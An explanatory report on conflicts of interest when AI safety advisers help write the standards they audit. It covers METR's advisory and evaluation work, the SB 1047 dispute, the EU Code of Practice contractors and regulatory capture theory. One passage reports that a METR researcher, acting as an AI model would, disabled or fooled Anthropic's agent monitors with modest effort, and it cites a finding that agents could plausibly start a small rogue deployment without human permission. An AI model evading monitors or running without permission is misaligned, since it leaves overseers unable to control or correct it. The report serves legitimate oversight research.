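# Conflicts of interest when AI safety advisers help write the standards they audit

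## What is the conflict when an adviser writes a standard and audits against it?

AI safety advisers help the companies that build advanced AI models design their safety policies, tests and controls. Some also help governments and standards bodies write safety standards, which set requirements for judging a product or an organisation. Some also audit AI companies, checking as an outside party whether a company's claims are true and whether it meets a standard. An adviser that does two or three of these things has a conflict of interest, because the wish to keep a client's goodwill or pride in its own earlier work could improperly influence its professional judgement. Credit rating agencies, accounting firms, product certifiers and doctors who write clinical guidelines have faced versions of the same problem.

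The question has become urgent in AI because six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) have committed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. The White House published the commitments on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reported that they are voluntary and set no date by which the auditors must finish. The companies first promised independent assessments in a September accord with the White House. *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) says that accord left open who qualifies to do the assessments, what independence requires and how to handle conflicts of interest. Avani Desai runs Schellman, which sells such assessments, so she has a commercial interest in the answer.

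### Three roles in one firm

Larkfield, an invented firm where everyone is honest, advises two AI developers on safety. One of its directors sits on the committee drafting a national standard for AI safety testing. Larkfield also sells audits against that standard to its two clients and to any other developer that wants one.

When Larkfield advises a developer and then audits it, it judges its own work, which accountants call self-review. Suppose its consultants designed the test that a client uses to find out whether a new model can break into computer networks. The audit team must later decide whether that test is good enough. Finding it inadequate would embarrass Larkfield, upset the client and perhaps invite a claim for bad advice. The auditors also share the consultants' training and methods, so if the consultants overlooked some way a model could hide its abilities, the auditors will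 probably overlook it too, even if they are willing to criticise the test. Desai gives the example of a firm that issues a favourable report on AI controls it helped to design, and adds that a narrow scope makes the problem worse, because customers may mistake limited findings for an endorsement of the whole system.

Larkfield has a financial interest in the standard it writes because it also sells audits against it. The committee may have to choose between a testing method that Larkfield sells and one that a competitor sells, or decide how often developers must buy an audit. Vague clauses also favour Larkfield, because its director was present at the drafting and knows what the committee meant. If developers keep passing audits while their models misbehave, the auditor ought to report that the standard is too weak, but Larkfield would be reporting on its own drafting.

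Some respectable institutions both write rules and check compliance with them. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body under government supervision, writes rules for American brokers and examines the brokers for compliance. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body for AI in July 2026. Rubio-Licht (2026), citing CNN, reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that by September leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry standards body that would test models before release. How worrying this is depends largely on who controls the body and whether it needs business from the companies it tests.

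Combining the remaining two roles, advising and writing, can bias the rule towards a client's interest. Larkfield's director knows what the firm's two clients already do. If the director proposes their current practice as the requirement, the clients pass without changing anything, while a third developer has to rebuild its procedures. If another committee member proposes something stricter, the director knows which clients would fail. The director may be acting in good faith, sincerely thinking the clients' practice is the best available, having helped to design it. Over many committees and years, such influence can amount to capture, the steering of regulation away from the public interest and towards the interests of the regulated industry.

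When one firm holds all three roles, the checks are no longer independent. Suppose Larkfield's staff wrongly believe that a particular test reliably reveals dangerous abilities. The consultants recommend the test to both clients. The director, who has seen two leading developers use it, argues for it on the committee, and the standard comes to require it. The auditors then confirm that the clients run the test correctly. An outsider who sees that a developer's policy, a national standard and an audit report all agree will naturally take this as strong evidence that the test works, even though all three rely on the same firm's opinion.

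### How a standard gets its force

The harm a badly drafted clause can do depends on what the standard obliges people to do. The weakest kind of standard is a published document that developers are free to ignore. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI, is of this kind. Companies adopt it because customers, insurers or investors ask for it, and a contract can make it binding between two parties.

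A document becomes a national standard when a state or its recognised standards body, such as the British Standards Institution, adopts or relies on it. Adoption usually follows a committee's consensus and a period of public comment. Adoption alone does not make compliance compulsory, but buyers and courts often treat a national standard as good evidence of what a careful company does.

The law can go further and refer to the standard by name. American states and cities do this with the National Electrical Code. A committee of volunteers at a private association agrees on its wording, and once a state or city adopts the code, electricians there must follow it by law.

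Under European Union product law, legislators set broad requirements and European standards bodies fill in the technical detail. Once the EU has published the reference of one of these harmonised standards, a product that meets it has a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities must treat it as meeting the legal requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. A company may use its own method instead, but then it must prove that the method is good enough. Most companies prefer the presumption, so in practice the drafting committee decides what the law demands of them. The EU's AI Act uses this mechanism. If Larkfield's director sat on such a committee, a convenient clause would protect the firm's clients legally as well as protecting their reputations.

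Some standards set out what a developer must do, and others set out how an auditor must work. In *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards*, Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024) separate "auditing standards" from "standards for audits" and note that neither need imply regulation. They doubt that any fixed text can keep up with AI. They argue that a standard suited to ChatGPT at its release in 2022 would have been wholly inadequate by the end of 2023, when the product had new underlying models and could handle images. They propose a standing board to keep audit methods up to date, as comparable bodies do for accounting and nuclear safety. Constant revision also requires constant expert advice, which gives advisers more opportunities to shape the standard.

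### Who checks the auditors

In established fields, auditors also have overseers. An authorised body accredits an auditor or certifier after formally checking that it is competent and impartial. This body reviews the auditor's procedures, watches some of its audits and can withdraw accreditation. The main international standard for firms that certify management systems, ISO/IEC 17021-1, also forbids them to sell consultancy on those systems, so Larkfield would have to give up part of its business to be accredited. Auditors of companies listed on American stock exchanges also have a public inspector, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board.

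Frontier AI has little of this. Evaluators, organisations that test models or review a developer's risk assessment, do much of the outside checking, often without a formal standard. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers grant access to non-public information through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. The paper recommends accrediting AI auditors and creating an "auditor of auditors" with government-approved standards and the power to revoke accreditation. Many of its contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, so they are proposing rules for their own industry. Their interest is less troubling than it might be because the rules would restrict that industry.

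### A risk to judgement

The usual modern definition of a conflict of interest comes from medicine. In 1993 the political philosopher Dennis Thompson described it as a set of conditions in which a secondary interest, such as financial gain, tends to unduly influence a professional's judgement about a primary interest, such as a patient's welfare (quoted in *Subconscious value influences on science*). In 2009 the Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body, built on Thompson's work and emphasised the risk. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* defines a conflict as a set of circumstances that creates a risk of undue influence. For an AI auditor, the primary interest is an accurate finding. Most secondary interests are legitimate, including Larkfield's wish to keep its clients, but they become objectionable when they outweigh the primary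 interest in a professional decision.

Under this definition, saying that someone has a conflict describes their situation, not their character. If the secondary interest distorts their judgement, the National Academies treat that as a separate offence, such as misconduct or a kickback, which calls for different procedures.

People who learn that they have a conflict often ask others to look at their motives or the quality of their work. The Institute replies that outsiders can seldom establish motives, and that trying would be slow and intrusive. The quality of the work is also hard to judge, since most people who rely on it lack the expertise, and experts may find an error only after the damage. Quality is especially hard to judge in AI audits because the public cannot inspect the model or the confidential evidence, and the first visible sign of a poor audit may be an accident.

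Not every profession uses this wording. *A cross‐sectional review of policies on conflicts of interest and funding* found that only 19 of the 54 clinical guideline manuals that dealt with disclosure defined the term. The American Academy of Family Physicians defines a conflict as conditions in which a secondary interest does unduly influence judgement, so declaring a conflict comes close to admitting undue influence. Two American heart associations instead use the phrase "relationships with industry", which the Institute of Medicine had criticised for obscuring the risk.

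Many policies sort conflicts into actual, potential and perceived ones. In common usage, a conflict is actual when the interest bears on a judgement the person is making now, as when Larkfield audits a client. It is potential when the interest would matter if the person's duties changed, as with a Larkfield consultant who might later join the audit team. It is perceived when outsiders suspect it, rightly or wrongly. The Institute of Medicine rejects the contrast between actual and perceived conflicts because it implies that no real conflict exists until someone gives in to the interest, and because it lets uninformed suspicion count as an accusation.

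Accounting rules cover the appearance of a conflict but limit whose suspicion counts. The ethics code of the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA, 2025) requires auditors to be independent in mind, meaning that they reach conclusions free of compromising influences, and independent in appearance. An auditor fails on appearance if a reasonable and informed third party, weighing all the relevant facts, would probably conclude that the auditor's objectivity had been compromised. This test addresses much of the Institute's worry about loose accusations. It also helps with AI evaluators, because people who know few of the facts often comment on their ties.

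### Five threats and five kinds of tie

The same code sorts the dangers to an accountant's judgement into five categories, and each has an easy parallel in AI.

| Threat | What the auditor may do | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | Let a financial or other interest sway its judgement | Larkfield softens a finding because the developer is about to renew its advisory contract |
| Self-review | Fail to evaluate properly its own or its colleagues' earlier work | Larkfield's auditors accept a hacking test because their colleagues built it |
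| Advocacy | Promote a client's position until it loses objectivity | A director defends a client's safety policy before legislators, then audits that policy |
| Familiarity | Grow too sympathetic through a long or close relationship | An auditor who has worked beside a safety team for years accepts its excuse for a failed test |
| Intimidation | Hold back because of real or perceived pressure | A developer hints that a critical report will cost the evaluator access to its next model |

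One circumstance can create several threats. Under the IESBA code, an accountant who finds a threat above an acceptable level must remove its cause, apply a safeguard that works, or decline the job. IESBA accepts that declining is the only adequate response to some threats.

Several kinds of ties can create these threats. Policies usually regulate financial ties because, according to the National Academies, money is easier to measure than other interests, which may corrupt just as much. Even small gifts can influence people without their noticing. Career ties arise when staff move, or hope to move, between developers and evaluators.

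Access to models is a tie more specific to AI. An evaluator that takes no money from a developer may still depend on it for access to unreleased models, and would have much less to publish without that access. *Perceived conflict of interest in health science partnerships* points out that avoiding a loss is also a benefit. The evaluator benefits from keeping its access, so a ban on developers' money wouldn't remove this conflict.

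Friendships and family ties are harder to regulate in a small field. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that METR, a non-profit evaluator, investigated a security incident between OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face. One of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who later joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. A METR spokesperson said that Christiano joined after the investigation had ended, and METR says it takes no funding from frontier developers. Curi also mentions an Anthropic employee who left to work at METR. AI companies and safety officials reply that the research community has always been close-knit and that former employees are well placed to evaluate models. These ties are not evidence that anyone altered a finding.

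The last kind is shared belief. Critics have singled out some evaluators for their closeness to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and includes many people who worry about AI catastrophe. There is some precedent for counting this in medicine, where the family physicians' definition includes "intellectual interests" as well as financial ones. But it is hard to tell from evaluators' beliefs which way they might be biased. An evaluator who fears catastrophe might judge every developer harshly, or might go easy on one whose founders share the fear. Almost anyone competent to audit an AI model will have views on whether AI is dangerous, so a rule against strong opinions would leave few auditors. It seems better to disclose beliefs and balance them within a team than to exclude people for them.

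Conflicts also vary in severity. The National Academies assess how likely undue influence is, based on the value of the secondary interest, the length and closeness of the relationship and how much discretion the professional has. They also assess how serious the harm would be, based on what is at stake, how many people it would reach and whether anyone independent reviews the decision. Larkfield does badly on most of these criteria. Its advisory work is continuous, and AI testing has few settled methods to limit its discretion. A biased clause in a standard affects every developer that follows it, not just the people who rely on one audit report, much as a clinical guideline can affect millions of patients.

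The Institute nonetheless allows a person with such a conflict to take part when the expected benefits exceed the risks and safeguards have made those risks acceptable. Its example is a scientist who holds the patent on a promising discovery and helps design an early trial of it, because nobody else may know how to administer the product safely. Larkfield's director could make a similar case for sitting on the committee, but it would be much harder to justify auditing Larkfield's own clients, because another competent firm could do that job.

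## Where have these roles overlapped in AI?

METR, the non-profit evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face incident, comes closest to combining all three roles. It has helped developers write their safety policies, contributed to standards and evaluated the same developers' models. The other known cases combine two roles at most, and some are only planned or alleged.

### METR and the developers' safety policies

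In September 2023 METR, then called ARC Evals, proposed that AI developers adopt responsible scaling policies. Under such a policy, a developer states which dangerous abilities its current protections can handle, and commits to pause if a model's abilities exceed that level. For example, it might promise to test whether each new model could help someone build a biological weapon. If a model could, the developer would have to block users from getting that help before releasing the model, and secure the model well enough to prevent its theft.

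METR wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) that it had been "consulting with several parties" on the idea. A footnote cites a blog post by Anthropic, a speech by Britain's technology secretary and a press release from a California state senator. This suggests that METR was talking to a developer and to politicians at about the same time. METR credited much of the intellectual content to the safety researcher Paul Christiano.

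Anthropic published the first of these policies that same month. In its announcement, it thanked ARC Evals for its expertise and called the group instrumental in designing Anthropic's evaluation procedures. In the policy, Anthropic described its commitments as "in the spirit of" the framework that Christiano and ARC Evals were developing. Both sides therefore confirm that METR advised Anthropic.

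METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says that the organisation was still helping AI companies develop their safety policies in autumn 2025, though it does not name them, and lists further such advice among possible projects for 2026. Sixteen companies promised to publish safety policies at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, and four more joined them later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies that had published one by December 2025, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. METR says that it introduced the concept, but this is not evidence that it helped write all twelve policies.

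METR hoped from the start that voluntary policies would provide practice for later rules. It expected industry standards, outside audits and regulation to follow, and thought that people who had implemented the policies would be valuable to regulators. It did not want regulators simply to copy what companies had chosen. After some readers worried that METR was offering the policies as an alternative to regulation, it edited the text in October 2023 to say that they were not a substitute.

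Legislators have since written similar policies into law. According to METR's (2026) guide to these laws, California's SB 53 has required large developers since January 2026 to publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. Developers must explain in the framework how they define the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, a central feature of the 2023 proposal. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027. Starting in 2028, Illinois's SB 315 will also require a yearly outside audit of whether each large developer has followed its framework. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must also write and carry out a safety and security framework.

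None of this proves that METR drafted any of the laws. But SB 53 gives developers' advisers more influence than they had in 2023. It requires developers to keep the promises in their own frameworks, with fines of up to $1 million per violation, so anyone who helps word a framework is helping to write a document that the state will enforce.

METR staff have also contributed to two standards. STREAM sets out what companies should disclose to show that their evaluations are rigorous, and currently covers chemical and biological weapons. AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for calling an AI evaluation independent.

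Meanwhile, METR was evaluating the developers. In the autumn of 2025 it reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models, and tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before release. It also published a summary of its recommendations to OpenAI on the risk assessment for gpt-oss-120b. METR was arguably both adviser and reviewer in that project, since it commented on OpenAI's methods and OpenAI then responded.

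In 2026 METR assessed whole companies. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used them. One METR researcher worked inside Anthropic for several weeks, testing the software monitors that the company uses to catch misbehaving AI agents. Acting in place of an AI model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. METR concluded that AI agents at the four companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. It also concluded that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation.

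These findings are unflattering to the developers, and METR has also criticised Anthropic's reasoning. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development was very low. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and found that Anthropic's evidence did not adequately support it. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used the model inside the company. METR objected that the sample was too small and the questions too coarse, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it. METR accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model, but would probably have rejected it on Anthropic's evidence alone.

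The review is good evidence that METR will publicly criticise a developer it has advised. It is weaker evidence about self-review, because METR was judging a survey and an argument from Anthropic. A harder test would be whether METR could find fault with a safety policy it had helped design.

METR also acknowledged in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that its work relies on strong working relationships with AI companies and that this affected how it ran the project. For example, it gave companies the option of leaving silently and set a relatively high bar for challenging the passages they wanted removed. METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication and told them it was giving notice rather than seeking approval, though it made minor edits in response to their comments.

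METR responds to concerns about its independence mainly by saying that it is funded by donations. It takes no money from AI companies, and says it cannot accept donations that frontier developers' employees make or direct. It does use significant free access to the companies' models, both for evaluations and for its research and engineering. It also has a conflict-of-interest policy and promises to disclose any conflicts it cannot remove. A small part of its income comes from the European AI Office, which supervises many of the same developers and pays METR to help with methods for assessing loss of control over AI.

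METR has therefore advised developers, contributed to standards and evaluated the developers it advised. On this evidence, it has not formally audited a developer against a standard it helped write, which would be the clearest form of the conflict.

### SB 1047 and Gray Swan

In 2024, California's SB 1047 prompted an argument over whether one of its supporters had a financial interest in it. The bill would have required outside audits of the largest AI models. One of its co-sponsors was the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that warns of extinction risks from AI. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, defended the bill in public and testified for it before a legislative committee on 2 July. Two weeks later Gray Swan, a company he had co-founded, announced its launch with two AI safety products.

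Pirate Wires, an outlet critical of SB 1047, argued that Hendrycks could profit from a market the bill would create, and claimed that the lobbying arm had effectively written the bill. Nathan Calvin, the lobbying arm's senior policy counsel, had given a different account on a podcast two months earlier. He said that State Senator Scott Wiener had approached the group and other co-sponsors for help fleshing out the bill, that the group gave technical advice, and that Wiener and his staff made the final decisions. Co-sponsors of California bills often help draft them, so the group clearly had some influence on the text, but the evidence does not show how much.

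Hendrycks replied that Gray Swan did not intend to sell the audits that SB 1047 required. Hendrycks said those audits would resemble the work of an accounting firm such as PwC, checking whether a developer had done what it said it would do, not whether its testing was good enough. Hendrycks also reported having no part in any such auditing work as an adviser to Gray Swan.

Pirate Wires answered that Gray Swan could benefit without conducting a single audit, because developers might buy its testing tools to prepare for one. This is a reasonable point, since a law that makes companies document their safety work will probably raise demand for safety tools, whoever does the audits. But the same would be true of almost any safety law supported by an expert with a business in the field, and it does not show that Hendrycks supported the bill for that reason. Pirate Wires also corrected its article,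 which had wrongly stated that the bill would let a new state agency designate the auditors.

Hendrycks later announced plans to divest from Gray Swan, which would remove the direct financial interest, but the lobbying arm had already helped with the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, so the bill never created the market that critics had in mind.

Through one organisation, Hendrycks was involved in a bill proposing a legal standard, and through another, Gray Swan, he had a stake in the sale of safety tools. Selling these tools is similar to advising developers, since both help developers meet requirements. Nobody has shown that Hendrycks or Gray Swan also audited developers against the bill.

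### The contractors behind the EU's Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets out steps that developers can take to comply with the AI Act. Signing it is voluntary, but a developer that declines, as Meta has, must show by other adequate means that it complies. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the chapter on safety and security. Anyone who influenced the wording of that chapter therefore influenced what several of the largest developers must do in practice.

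The European Commission appointed thirteen experts in September 2024 to draft the code, and they gathered comments through plenary sessions and workshops. Euronews (2025) reported that the Commission's AI Office also awarded a contract for help with the process to two consultancies, Wavestone of France and Intellera of Italy, and to the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank.

In June 2025 the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. They alleged that the consultancies had conflicts of interest. According to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025), the groups also claimed that the Commission had failed to respond when they raised their concerns.

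The complaint is an allegation by groups that campaign against corporate influence, and it does not establish that a contractor changed any clause. The Commission also has some defence, because it appointed the thirteen experts to do the drafting and hired the contractors to support them. But people who organise consultations and summarise hundreds of comments have some influence over which comments the drafters notice, even if they never propose a sentence.

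If the complaint is right, the contractors worked on a standard while they had an interest in the companies it governs. The AI Office, not the contractors, judges compliance. It receives developers' frameworks and risk reports and has had enforcement powers since August 2026.

The AI Office buys outside help with assessing models. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* described a €9.08 million tender for technical assistance, split into six lots, with separate ones for risks such as cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. A consortium led by FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, won the lot on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. FAR.AI says in *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* that it will give the AI Office threat models, benchmarks and assessments of frontier models. SecureBio (2026), which will develop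 the tests for biological threats, names SaferAI and GovAI among the other consortium members.

Under this arrangement, the same consortium designs the tests and assesses the models. If a benchmark misses a dangerous ability, the organisation that built it may be slow to notice when using it to judge a model. But the regulator is the client, so the consortium does not depend on developers for this income and has less reason to design tests that their models will pass.

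### The European standards committee

A different group, JTC 21, writes the harmonised standards for the AI Act. It is a joint committee on AI run by two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC. Its standards mainly concern "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that employers use to screen job applicants, whereas the Code of Practice covers the general-purpose models made by OpenAI, Anthropic and others. A seat on JTC 21 therefore gives less direct influence over frontier developers than work on the code did.

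Experts join the committee through national standards bodies, one of which, the British Standards Institution, also sells certification. Their employers usually pay for their time. This favours large companies, which can spare staff for years of meetings, and consultancies, which can later sell what they learn about the standards. Corporate Europe Observatory reported in January 2025 that more than half of the committee members it had identified worked for companies or consultancies. That count does not show who wrote which clause. Many members from industry may also know more about building AI systems than anyone else on the committee.

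SaferAI is part of a consortium contracted to assess frontier models for the AI Office. The contract is evidence only of that assessment work. If SaferAI also held a seat on JTC 21, it would be helping to write European AI standards while helping a regulator judge developers. It would have a third role only if it also advised the developers.

### Private standards and the people who sell them

Companies can also write standards without any public body. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) wrote AIUC-1, a private standard for AI agents, and sells insurance. In 2026 it announced a joint offering with the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants. According to Desai, the offering pairs certification against AIUC-1 with a SOC 2 examination, in which an accounting firm reports on a company's controls for areas such as security and privacy. The offering includes technical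 tests of AI agents, repeated every quarter because the risks change.

Insurance gives AIUC an unusual mix of incentives. An insurer that pays for the damage done by a certified agent has good reason to want a demanding standard, because it will lose money if the tests are poor. But it also wants customers, and may attract more if the certificate is easy to get. Which incentive is stronger depends largely on how much of a loss the insurer would bear, since a policy with a low limit or many exclusions would leave most of the cost of a bad certificate with somebody else.

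The AICPA has a commercial interest, because it publishes the criteria for SOC 2 examinations and its members sell those examinations. But the accounting firms that carry out the examinations are separate from AIUC, which gives part of the checking some independence from the standard's author. AIUC is known to write a standard and run a certification scheme based on it, but there is no evidence in this arrangement that it also advises companies seeking certification.

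AIUC also helps fund AVERI, a non-profit that aims to make outside audits of frontier AI effective and universal. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher and the lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, co-founded AVERI in 2025. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage reports that its staff helped write AEF-1 and that it wants to develop a stricter "gold standard" for frontier audits. AVERI also builds tools for auditors and plans to run pilot audits with companies, where it would be testing methods that it hopes to see in a standard.

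Brundage says that AVERI is not exactly trying to be an auditor and wants only to get the practice started. Its pilot audits are useful because a workable standard is easier to write after attempting a few. Brundage names AVERI's main donors and says that none provides a majority of its money. The donors include several current and former employees of frontier AI companies, though no current executives, and five developers have offered AVERI free use of their models. AVERI therefore has links, which it has disclosed, to the companies it would like others to audit. It has worked on a standard and plans to carry out audits, but Brundage does not describe it advising developers on their safety policies.

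### A standards body for the industry

Hassabis proposed an AI counterpart to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) that would deliberately combine writing standards with testing against them. He argued that rapid progress calls for testing that is "dynamic, adaptable, and rigorous". A single body could revise its standards as soon as its testers found them inadequate. Rubio-Licht, relying on CNN, reports that Hassabis's essay prompted the developers' talks about such a body, which were under way before public alarm about AI grew in September 2026.

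The main worry is that the companies would be designing their own examiner. FINRA has the same difficulty in principle, since brokers belong to it and pay its fees. But FINRA's government supervisor, the Securities and Exchange Commission, must approve most changes to its rules. American AI developers have no equivalent regulator. Curi reports that the White House wants the industry to find ways to police itself, and quotes an official who said that the top companies "need to come to a consensus on what they want". A body founded on those terms could do useful testing, but nobody outside the industry could overrule it.

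Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers cannot change companies' behaviour by themselves. Bogen wants measurement standards, a duty to fix the faults that testers find, and a clear division of responsibilities. That division would be hard to arrange inside a body whose standards and powers both depended on its members' agreement.

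Elon Musk has suggested that American and Chinese developers test each other's models instead. Rivals have the expertise and little reason to be lenient, except that the competitor they test will soon be testing them. They also have reason to exaggerate each other's faults. Curi reports that some people think the idea is unlikely to succeed because the companies compete so fiercely.

### How often one body holds all three roles

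The table sets out the roles for which there is evidence.

| Case | Advises developers | Helps write standards | Audits or evaluates |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Yes, on safety policies since 2023 | Yes, STREAM and AEF-1 | Yes, but no formal audit against those standards |
| Hendrycks, through two organisations | Partly: co-founded a firm selling safety tools | Yes, SB 1047 | No |
| Code of Practice contractors | Alleged conflict of interest | Yes, in support of the drafters | No |
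| SaferAI | Not shown | Not shown | Yes, in a consortium working for the EU |
| AIUC | Not shown; sells insurance | Yes, AIUC-1 | Runs a certification scheme |
| AVERI | Not shown | Yes, AEF-1 | Pilot audits planned |
| Proposed industry body | Not proposed | Proposed | Proposed |

Of the seven examples, only METR has evidence in all three columns, and only if evaluations count as audits. Organizations that hold all three roles therefore seem rare at present, while those that hold two are easy to find. However, seven examples cannot give a reliable rate, partly because METR and AVERI are visible because, to their credit, they publish a good deal about their own work and funding. A commercial firm could go unnoticed if it advised a developer under a confidential contract, sent an employee to a standards committee and later audited the same developer.

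## How can the overlap weaken a standard or an audit?

For half a century, economists have studied how businesses gain influence over the rules that govern them. Their theory of regulatory capture is about public regulators, but much of it also applies to a committee whose members advise or audit the companies it writes rules for.

### Who pays for a favourable rule

George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. In his account, an industry buys favourable rules from politicians with votes and money. A small industry can win out over the public because each of its members has a lot at stake, while each voter loses too little to make the rule worth learning about. Stigler estimated that quotas on imported oil cost Americans at least $5 billion a year, but few of them had a reason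 to study the quotas.

Stigler thought an industry would usually rather be protected from newcomers than receive cash, because newcomers would claim a share of the cash. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not allowed a single new trunk line since its creation in 1938.

Technical rules can restrict competition just as licences can. In the early 1930s, when American railways were losing freight to trucks, Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but just 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Comparing all the states, Stigler found that weight limits tended to be looser where farmers owned more trucks, and where railways made longer hauls and so faced less competition from trucks. He also tested what influenced when states began to license eleven occupations, but admitted that those results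 were not robust.

Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler's article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", although readers now identify the article with that idea. An anniversary essay in ProMarket puts overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses.

Sam Peltzman's *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976) gives a less absolute account. It assumes that a regulator wants as much political support as possible. Raising a regulated price wins support from producers and loses it among consumers, so the regulator stops when a further rise would lose as much support as it gained. The price usually ends up between the competitive level and the one a monopolist would choose, so the industry rarely gets everything it wants. By the same reasoning, a standards committee would set a requirement somewhat weaker than the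 public would want, but not so absurdly weak that everybody would notice.

Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole's 1991 model adds hidden information. A legislature relies on an agency to find out a firm's true costs. If a low-cost firm can pass for a high-cost one, the legislature overpays it and the firm keeps the excess as profit. The agency sometimes finds proof that the costs are low. It cannot forge this proof but can suppress it, and the firm will pay for its silence up to the profit it would otherwise lose. The payment could be a later job instead of cash. The legislature can reward the agency for disclosure by at least as much as the firm could offer, or change the payment rules so that the firm gains less from hiding its low costs.

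Larkfield, the invented firm that advises two developers, helps write a standard and sells audits against it, could easily end up in the agency's position. Its consultants might discover that a client's safeguards fail under a kind of attack that the rest of the committee has never heard of. The director can keep quiet and the client can renew the contract without either mentioning a bargain. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists this gap in knowledge as one of three features that make AI prone to capture, along with rapid innovation and the concentration of resources in a few companies. Lawmakers who know they lack expertise ask experts, who often have an interest in the answer.

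### Influence without payment

A regulator may also lean towards an industry sincerely. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, tried to explain why American bank regulators so often took the banks' side in the two decades before 2008. Kwak proposed three influences that need no bribe and no bad argument:

- **Identity:** regulators more readily adopt the views of people they see as members of their own group.
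- **Status:** they more readily adopt the views of people they consider socially, financially or intellectually superior.
- **Relationships:** they more readily adopt the views of people in their social circle.

Laboratory experiments give the first two some support. People sorted into groups on trivial grounds give more money to members of their own group. In another experiment, players offered more money to people labelled "stars" after a trivia quiz, although the researchers had in effect assigned the labels at random. The stakes were small and the settings artificial, so the experiments show that these tendencies exist but not how much they matter in a regulator's office. Kwak's evidence from real offices is mostly anecdotal. In 2010, staff setting up a new consumer protection agency visited a large financial company. An employee of the company's existing bank regulator was also in the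 room, and said "No, I'm one of you" to an executive who had mistaken the employee for one of the new agency's staff.

Larkfield's staff would feel all three influences. They work beside the developers' safety teams, may admire them as the field's leading experts, and meet them at the same conferences. A safety consultant who thinks of a client's engineers as colleagues will tend to believe their explanation of a failed test. Rules against payments would not prevent this, and the consultant could truthfully deny wanting to do the client a favour.

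Kwak concedes that cultural capture is nearly impossible to prove, because people can usually give respectable reasons for what they believe. For example, in the 1990s the regulator of national banks issued a rule that helped Citibank defeat a customer's lawsuit over late fees. The rule looks like a favour, but its defenders could argue that sparing banks from fifty different state rules on fees makes credit cheaper.

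### What it takes to prove capture

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, think that people allege capture far too easily. They define it as a process in which regulation is "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and towards the regulated industry, by the industry's own intent and action. Anyone who alleges it should therefore:

1. set out an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could defeat;
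2. show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's;
3. show that the industry intended this and acted to bring it about, effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of the change.

Most charges fail on the third point, often because the accuser offers a motive instead of an action. Scholars have repeatedly quoted an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railway president against trying to abolish the new railway commission, because it would come to share the railways' views. Carpenter and Moss point out that the letter is a prediction by one man with a stake in the matter, and contains no evidence that the commission ever came to share those views.

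Other accusers infer intent from results, as Stigler recommended. But almost any rule makes somebody better off, so anyone who looks for winners will almost always find some. When large textile firms stopped asking for changes to American limits on cotton dust, the economist Kip Viscusi inferred that they valued the rule as a barrier to new competitors. Carpenter and Moss reply that the rule might have lasted because the public supported it, or because American laws are hard to change. Even for the Civil Aeronautics Board, which they consider the best-documented American case, they say proof of the industry's intent and action is hard to find.

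The charge that Dan Hendrycks stood to profit from California's SB 1047 also does not meet this test. It suggests a motive, which Hendrycks disputed, but does not show that any clause departed from the public interest or that he pushed for that departure to benefit Gray Swan.

Carpenter and Moss accept that such a strict test will miss some real cases. That is reasonable when deciding whether to accuse someone or abolish an agency. It would be a poor test for deciding who may sit on a committee, because a conflict of interest is a risk, and managing it means acting before there is any harm to prove.

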